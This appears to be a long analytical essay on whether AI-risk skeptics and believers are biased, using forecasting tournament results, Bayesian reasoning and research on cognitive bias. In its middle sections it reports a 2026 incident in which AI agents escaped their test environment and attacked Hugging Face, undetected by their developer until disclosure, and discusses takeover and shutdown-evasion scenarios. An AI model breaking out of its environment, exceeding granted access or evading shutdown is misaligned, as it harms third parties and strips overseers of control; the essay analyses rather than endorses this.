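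Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, which is the most important limit on the charge of bias. If the same bias made people underestimate both AI's progress and its dangers, less accurate forecasters should have given lower estimates of the risk, and they did not. The test is weak because the accuracy scores covered energy and weapons as well as AI, which could have hidden a link confined to AI.

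### Underrating capability and underrating catastrophe

A forecaster who is wrong about how soon AI will win a mathematics medal can still be right about whether it will kill everyone. The probability of extinction also depends on whether powerful AI systems will have goals that threaten people, whether anyone will stop them, and whether they will be able to kill people in remote places. Tournament participants argued about these three questions, and the four AI results don't resolve them.

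A survey after the tournament shows how much the speed of AI development mattered. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, meaning that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labor or would transform the world just as much.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
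| By 2100, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The assumption more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate for 2100, so a skeptic who now expects faster progress than he did in 2022 should usually raise his estimate of the risk. But even when the superforecasters assumed that such machines would exist, they gave only half the probability that the experts gave without that assumption. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so correcting the superforecasters' errors about capability would close only a small part of the gap.

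The institute's 2023 follow-up, a collaboration between skeptics and concerned participants, supports this. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether an AI would solve at least one of a group of famous open mathematics problems by 2030. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant 10%. The skeptics also thought a milestone in AI coding was slightly more likely (70% against 65%). They expected at least as much of AI in these two areas as the concerned group did, but still put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.1%.

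### Later forecasts and questions for 2030

In a later panel, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did on at least one question. The institute asked the panel, which included AI scientists, economists and people from industry, when AI would outperform top human forecasters on a test called ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation, but the figures come from the institute.

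The 2023 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, gave AI only a 19% chance of being more accurate than a team of ten superforecasters by 2030. The two tests and the people differ, but the contrast suggests that superforecasters have raised their expectations as AI has improved. They did so even though they are paid for their forecasting skill, which would give them a self-interested reason to doubt that a machine could replace them.

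Risk believers can also err consistently in one direction, by expecting too much. Karger and colleagues report that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These believers also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no embarrassing result is due soon. If so, skeptics are equally free to do this, because nobody will be able to check their estimates for 2100 for a long time either.

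The forecasts from the 2023 collaboration should be more informative. They included 34 different questions that will be settled by 2030, nearly all about whether some new event would happen, such as a war between major powers, a pause in AI research or a law requiring companies to test AI systems. Adding up each group's median probabilities suggests that the skeptics expected roughly four of these events and the concerned group between eight and nine. If ten or more happen, the skeptics will have expected too little change, and if only three or four do, the concerned group will have expected too much. Because many of the events are connected, even a clear result would be weaker evidence than the same result from 34 independent questions.

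One outcome of a forecasting question can be much stronger evidence than the other. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Experts therefore gave a yes nine times the probability that superforecasters did, while superforecasters gave a no only about 1.09 times the probability that experts did (0.99 / 0.91). Skeptics will gain support only gradually from years without a breakthrough, but a single breakthrough could count heavily against them.

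### The skeptics' own conditions

The fairest way to test skeptics is to use conditions they accepted in advance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the 2023 skeptics would change their views if real AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities. The table gives their median answers for five events that could happen by 2030. Their usual estimate of the risk was 0.10%.

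| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 if it does |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world | 1% | 1% |
| An AI system intentionally changes or heavily influences the result of a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% |
| An AI system causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% |
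| An AI system creates and releases a better AI programmer that nobody asked for or approved | 2% | 0.21% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% |

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. In one, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attack was the kind of real demonstration skeptics had asked for, but it does not clearly meet any of the five conditions.

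The attack caused far less harm than the third condition requires, and it was neither election interference nor the release of better AI software. It came closer to meeting the first condition, since agents that break into another company's systems have gained access that nobody gave them. But they may still depend on their developer's computers and stop when the developer switches them off. METR investigated the attack, and the first condition would be met only if METR or a similar group concluded that leading models have all three abilities.

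The last condition is the hardest to judge. Stopping a group of agents may not count as disabling the AI system, because the developer can keep using the same model elsewhere. People could also disagree about whether the agents were seeking power. If the agents broke in because it helped with their assigned task, a skeptic could call them badly supervised tools, while a believer could reply that instrumental convergence predicts this behavior.

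A partial match should still move a skeptic somewhat. The median answers for the first condition imply how informative the skeptics thought such a finding would be. By Bayes' rule, the chance that METR would find these abilities by 2030 if a catastrophe were coming by 2100 is

(1% × 1%) / 0.1% = 10%

If no catastrophe is coming, the chance of the finding is just under 1%, so it would have a likelihood ratio of about 10. A skeptic who thinks the attack on Hugging Face has a ratio of 3 should raise his probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.3%. He would then have responded to the evidence as he had promised and still be a skeptic, so his continued skepticism doesn't prove that he ignored the attack.

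One skeptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, explained in 2023 why even the first condition might not point to disaster. The systems' abilities might be very weak, and the systems might not be loose in the world, might never harm anyone, and might be unable to improve themselves. The finding would also probably lead people to work harder on safety. The attack weakens the second and third reasons, since the agents acted outside their test environment and harmed another company. It does not affect the reason about self-improvement, and the last reason depends on what companies and governments do next.

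Some of the concerned participants thought the same finding would make them less worried, because it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous behavior in time. The attack on Hugging Face offers little of that reassurance, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

It is hard to tell which public skeptics have revised their views since the attack, because few of them give probabilities. Two months after the attack, Zuckerberg argued that users won't want disobedient agents. That is a reason to expect companies to fix the problem, but he could have given it whether or not the attack had worried him. LeCun's doubts about language models don't show whether he has revised his views either, since agents can do serious harm without human-level intelligence. The 11 skeptics from 2023 are easier to test because they wrote down their estimates. The institute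 could ask them for new estimates and reasons, and compare both with what they said before the attack.

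## The same charges aimed at risk believers

Skeptics can answer most of these charges with similar ones against believers. If a believer says a skeptic can't imagine a disaster because she has never lived through one, she can reply that he imagines disasters too easily because he has read so many stories about them. The table pairs six charges with their counterparts.

| Charge against skeptics | Counterpart against risk believers | Evidence for the counterpart |
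|---|---|---|
| Normalcy bias | Vivid scenarios seem more probable to them than they are | Good for people in general, from experiments that Yudkowsky describes. A vivid story had no clear effect on the AI experts in Field's study. |
| Rejecting strange ideas | A taste for contrarian ideas | A guess by early reviewers of the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, who did not measure it. |
| Optimism | Attention to bad news | Indirect and mixed. Most people in the updating studies favored good news, but a minority in the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues leaned toward the threat. |
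| Company pay | Safety careers and grants | Wealthy donors have given hundreds of millions of dollars. This establishes a motive, but not an effect on anyone's estimate. |
| Dread | The sense of importance that a looming apocalypse gives | An accusation by a commenter, who offered no measurements. |
| Distrust of outsiders | Deference to one's own circle | Some direct evidence. The concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues expected to follow their peers, but so did the skeptics. |

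### Stories and long lists

The evidence on vivid scenarios comes from research on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events in it. Yudkowsky describes a study in which one group of professional analysts judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, even though an invasion was only one way relations could have broken down.

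Detail can also affect how much people will pay. Business students about to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip, although the widest cover should have been worth the most.

A believer who describes how a particular AI escapes from a particular laboratory and builds a virus may therefore make catastrophe seem more likely, even though that specific scenario is less likely than catastrophe in general. Reassurance can mislead people in the same way. Yudkowsky gives the example of a claim that nobody needs to worry about a danger because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of the five could be fatal.

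He also reports that people overestimate the chance that many likely events will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will. Suppose seven independent safeguards each have a 90% chance of working. The chance that all seven work is

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

and the chance that at least one fails is about 52%. If survival depends on all seven, someone who overestimates the 48% will feel too safe. If instead a catastrophe requires seven steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the same mistake will make him too frightened. The error can favor either side, depending on which outcome needs the long list, and the two sides disagree about that.

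Fiction could also lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members are African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 15 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though they all knew the number came from a wheel. Yudkowsky suspects that a whole film affects people's judgment more than such a number does. Seeing many films about robot uprisings may make an uprising too easy to believe in, but Yudkowsky points out that the world usually gets saved in films, which may make viewers too confident of surviving one.

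### Odd ideas and familiar company

Some people may believe in AI catastrophe because they enjoy ideas that others find outlandish. Early reviewers of the 2023 collaboration suggested that the concerned participants might be more open to experience than the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered email more readily, which may mean the skeptics were more conscientious. Neither trait shows who was right, because openness could lead someone to accept a bad argument or to consider a good one, and a conscientious forecaster can work hard from wrong assumptions.

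The charge of deference has better support, since the concerned participants expected to lower their estimates if several named alignment researchers lowered theirs. If believers simply copied the people around them, though, the field should be fairly uniform. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which collected the views of AI safety experts, found more opposition to the standard views than its author had expected, and more division than an outsider might infer. But many respondents still thought the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, and people who disagree about nearly everything else can still defer to one another about whether the danger is large.

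### Fear of a changed future

The economist Robin Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, attributes much of the alarm about AI to a general discomfort with the distant future. After four decades among futurists and their audiences, he thinks most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They usually stay calm by telling themselves it is all science fiction. In his view, chatbots made this harder to believe, and many people became frightened.

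If Hanson is right, evidence had as little to do with most people's earlier calm about AI risk as with their later alarm. His theory therefore counts against both ordinary believers and ordinary skeptics who dismiss AI risk as science fiction.

Hanson also argues that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. He assumes that human cultures are very flexible, that over the past 100,000 years they have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that these rates of change will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, some of us may live to come into conflict with these descendants, who would be more powerful than us. Yet people say they worry far more about AI with alien values than about humans with alien values, and Hanson thinks they can't explain much about why.

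One reader objected that he and his friends welcome new technology in general and worry about superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. If believers mostly feared change, they should also be unusually hostile to nuclear power and human genetic engineering, two technologies that Hanson says the public rejected after glimpsing the future they would bring. Pollsters could check this. Yudkowsky doesn't fit the pattern, since he originally expected AI to bring larger benefits than any other technology. But these few people don't represent the public, and Hanson's theory may be right about people who had never thought about AI until they tried a chatbot.

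Another reader noted that everyone dies in the scenario people fear most. Hanson mentions this but doesn't list it among the main differences between a future with hostile AI and one with strange descendants. The differences he lists are how the descendants are made, how fast things change, and whether a single AI takes over. He thinks a takeover by a single AI would make obsolete humans less likely to keep their property.

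Hanson also makes arguments that don't rely on psychology. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that many competing organizations will supply AI, and that they will test and monitor it closely because they are liable for the damage it causes. He expects the worst failures to resemble military coups or managers stealing from a company's owners, which wouldn't usually threaten the rest of the world. He also argues that kindness isn't the main thing stopping working adults from killing retirees and taking their savings. He says economists credit the threat of punishment and the fear of becoming the next victims, both of which could restrain AI systems too.

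He concedes that a coalition of AI systems and their allies could seize other people's assets, and that most humans might then be killed or starve, though he thinks such a revolution is possible without AI as well. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against his claim about monitoring, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. But the attack did not come close to threatening the rest of the world.

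Carlsmith replied to Hanson's accusation that worried people "other" AI, or treat it as a suspect outsider. He agrees that they fear something different from themselves, but says this can be reasonable. If Bob differs from his neighbors in that he likes murdering people, they should keep him away from power. The accusation therefore holds only if AI systems won't be more dangerous than future humans. Hanson expects companies to train AI to fit into the human economy, and Carlsmith thinks he concludes too quickly from this that AI will have humanlike values. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson takes for granted that laws will keep protecting people once AI systems hold most of the physical power.

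Carlsmith finds Hanson's point about our descendants more interesting. But if our descendants' values would horrify us even after careful reflection, that is a reason to worry about them too, rather than to worry less about AI. He admits that he is uncomfortable with the idea of controlling future people's values.

A commenter defended Hanson by arguing that clever people could probably overpower everyone else but have never united to do it, because they have no common cause, and that AI systems might not unite against humans either. Another commenter replied that the result for humans could be much the same even if the systems acted separately. By then the dispute was about how AI systems will behave, which doesn't depend on whether anyone fears change.

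### People who already believed

Critics of AI safety research also argue that researchers believed in the risk before they joined the field, so their agreement is poor evidence for it. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey of people working in AI safety and governance, who were more worried on average than the AI experts in earlier surveys. This is unsurprising, since they have devoted their careers to the problem.

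An onlooker can learn little from agreement within such a field. Suppose 1,000 people study the case for AI risk, and 60% of those it convinces take a job in AI safety, compared with 1% of the others. If the case convinces 50 people, 30 of them join the field along with about ten of the unconvinced, so about three-quarters of the field believes in the risk. If it convinces 500 people, 300 of them join along with five others, and 98% of the field believes. The onlooker would find strong agreement either way, although a case that convinces half of those who study it is probably much better than one that convinces a twentieth.

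The selection argument gives onlookers a good reason not to treat a count of worried safety researchers as a poll of neutral experts. But it weakens the charge that these researchers believe in the risk because they are paid to. If they believed in it before they joined the field, their salaries and grants did not create the belief, though the money may make it harder to give up. An accuser who makes both charges has to say which part of the belief each one explains.

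People may also have joined the field because an argument persuaded them, which is a good reason to join. *Analyze transcripts*, an analysis of Gates's interviews with AI researchers, reports that 15% of those who answered a follow-up months later said the interview had led them to do something new at work. They were describing their own behavior, and a new action at work is far from a new career, but they heard the case before they acted, as one would expect if reasons brought people into the field.

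Selection can also affect the skeptics. A superforecaster who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may leave forecasting to work on safety, which makes the remaining superforecasters more skeptical on average. The two groups can therefore end up with very different views even if nobody in either group was biased.

### Who has more to lose

Both sides could be biased, but not equally. A commenter on the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues allowed that superforecasters might have some bias, but argued that they had little to lose by raising their estimates, while people in AI safety get a "quasi-religious sense of meaning" from the story of a world that needs saving. Safety researchers' jobs could also bias them, since few donors would pay for research on a danger they considered negligible.

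Risk believers reply that AI developers have much stronger incentives to play down the risk. Someone who wanted to get rich would do much better to found an AI company than to study how AI might go wrong, and developers would rather the public see them as inventors than as a menace.

Both sides are right about who has more to lose, but they are comparing safety researchers with different skeptics. A safety researcher probably has more to lose by changing his mind than a skeptical superforecaster does, but he has less to lose than a skeptical founder with billions of dollars in shares. So neither comparison supports a general claim that skeptics, or believers, are more biased.

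Many people on both sides have almost nothing to lose by being wrong. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, the philosopher Joshi examines beliefs that other people scrutinize but that do the holder almost no harm if they are wrong. He starts from political partisans, who can reason in lazy or biased ways and apparently do so *more* when they know more about politics. An opinion about AI in 2100 often has both features. A student whose friends all work on AI safety and an engineer whose friends all laugh at it would each lose something by disagreeing with their friends, even though being wrong would not hurt them.

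This applies less well to full-time safety researchers, because someone who gives up another career to work on a danger that doesn't exist has wasted years. That risk gives her a reason to check the arguments carefully before she joins, but also a reason to avoid finding a flaw in them once she has.

A critic could use jobs and status to explain any belief, including the views of people who study climate change or nuclear war. To test the charge that AI safety grants bias people's views, a funder could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should start out with similar views. If the winners gave higher estimates of the risk than the others a year later, the money, or the work and colleagues that came with it, would be a likely cause.

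### Why the other side looks biased

People on each side find the charges they make convincing, and psychologists have a partial explanation. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight well-known biases in neutral language to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly each one affected them and the average American. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. They also rated one of their own parents as less biased than the average American.

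Stanford students might really be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The students still rated themselves as less biased (5.05 against 5.85), but the gap was smaller and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. They did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, nerves before a speech, or underestimating how long their work would take. People eventually notice these failings, but a biased judgment feels like an ordinary one.

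A survey of 76 travelers at San Francisco's airport gave broadly similar results. In a further study, participants who had rated themselves better than average read how a bias could have produced that rating, and still insisted it was accurate. The samples were small, but later researchers treat the effect as established. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) cites studies that found it in children.

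Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, identifies two main sources of the blind spot apart from vanity. People look inside themselves for signs of bias, although bias mostly operates unconsciously. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so anyone who sees it differently must be biased. A believer who searches his mind for a craving for importance will find arguments about AI instead, and so will a skeptic who searches hers for fear of death. But each can easily see the other's salary, friends and habits.

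Podcast guests' arguments give little sign that one side reasons while the other relies only on emotion. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises on any given topic. The researchers had thought that optimists might rely on forecasts and pessimists on values.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) argues in *Bias* that it is rational for people's opinions about who is biased to depend on their opinions about the subject. On his account, a bias in the bad sense is a systematic departure from an objective norm, such as accuracy. Someone who knows that a parcel weighs two kilograms and sees three scales in a row show less will conclude that the scales read low. Likewise, someone who thinks the risk from AI is 20% will think that forecasters who keep saying 0.1% lean toward denial, and someone who thinks it is 0.1% will think that people who keep saying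 20% lean toward alarm. Both are being consistent, but if an accusation of bias follows from an opinion about the risk, it can't also be evidence for that opinion.

This doesn't put the two accusers in equally good positions, since one of them may be reasoning well. In *Bias Defended*, Kelly argues that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to hold firm when others disagree. But it is hard to tell which one you are, because introspection is unreliable. Kelly acknowledges in *In defense of bias* (2025) that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research.

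The philosopher Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often, if ever, attributing bias to opponents can help someone rationally keep a disputed belief. Suppose a risk believer learns that optimism makes most people's estimates of danger about a third too low. If he raises the skeptics' estimates by half to correct for this, he should raise his own by half too, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. To settle the disagreement in his favor, he needs evidence that optimism affects them and not him. His feeling of being objective isn't such evidence, because the skeptics feel objective too.

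### Yudkowsky's warning to his readers

Yudkowsky supplied believers with much of the psychology they use against skeptics, and he warned them about it in the same 2008 chapter. After describing experiments in which politically knowledgeable students were the most biased, he imagines a reader who dismisses the result as the experimenters' own confirmation bias. He says he would then have harmed that reader by teaching him "another bias of which to accuse people". He had made the same point a year earlier in a blog post, *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*.

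Yudkowsky is especially wary of research on overconfidence, because readers who learn about it can use it against any expert they dislike. In one study, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and 42.6% of the answers fell outside them. Yudkowsky avoids mentioning such results unless he has first discussed confirmation bias, and he tells readers who lower their trust in experts to lower their trust in themselves as well. He applies the same doubt to himself. He once put a 90% chance on people developing AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018, and later came to regard that statement as "complete gibberish".

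In a closing section called "A final caution", Yudkowsky argues that any true but uncomfortable idea will resemble some psychological error. A critic might call a novel about an asteroid strike a symptom of the author's inability to cope with modern society, but anyone who wants the yearly probability of a strike has to study astronomy. He thinks some charges are less open to abuse than others. Accusing someone of the conjunction fallacy leads naturally to a list of the details that make his story improbable, which both sides can discuss, while accusing him of a hidden fear gives them nothing specific to examine. Yudkowsky still thinks it is better to know about biases than not to, provided that "the one whom you must watch above all is yourself".

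### When the charges cancel

Suppose the charges against both sides succeed equally. An onlooker thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A biased skeptic denies it, and his denial is only 1.2 times as probable if the risk is low as if it is high. A biased believer then asserts it, and her assertion is only 1.2 times as probable if the risk is high as if it is low. If their errors are independent, the new odds are

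0.25 × (1 / 1.2) × 1.2 = 0.25

The onlooker is back at 20%. The two statements have canceled, and they would do so wherever the onlooker had started.

| Onlooker's starting probability of high risk | After the skeptic's denial | After the believer's assertion as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7% | 2% |
| 20% | 17% | 20% |
| 70% | 66% | 70% |

Equal bias therefore doesn't make the two views equally probable. If the onlooker moves from 20% to 50% because he hears that both sides are biased, he has let two nearly worthless statements change his estimate. His estimate should depend on the rest of his evidence. If he is at 20% and later sees a safety test whose result is three times as probable if the risk is high, his odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of about 43%. A reassuring result of the same strength would instead lower his estimate from 20% to about 8%.

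The statements also cancel only if they are equally weak. If the skeptic's denial had a ratio of 1.5 and the believer's assertion a ratio of 1.1, hearing both would lower the 20% to about 15%. An onlooker who thinks superforecasters have less at stake than safety researchers might reasonably use these unequal numbers, and one listening to a company founder might reverse them.

It also doesn't follow that the truth lies halfway between the two sides. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%. The ordinary average of those figures is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, so anyone splitting the difference would have to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of six.
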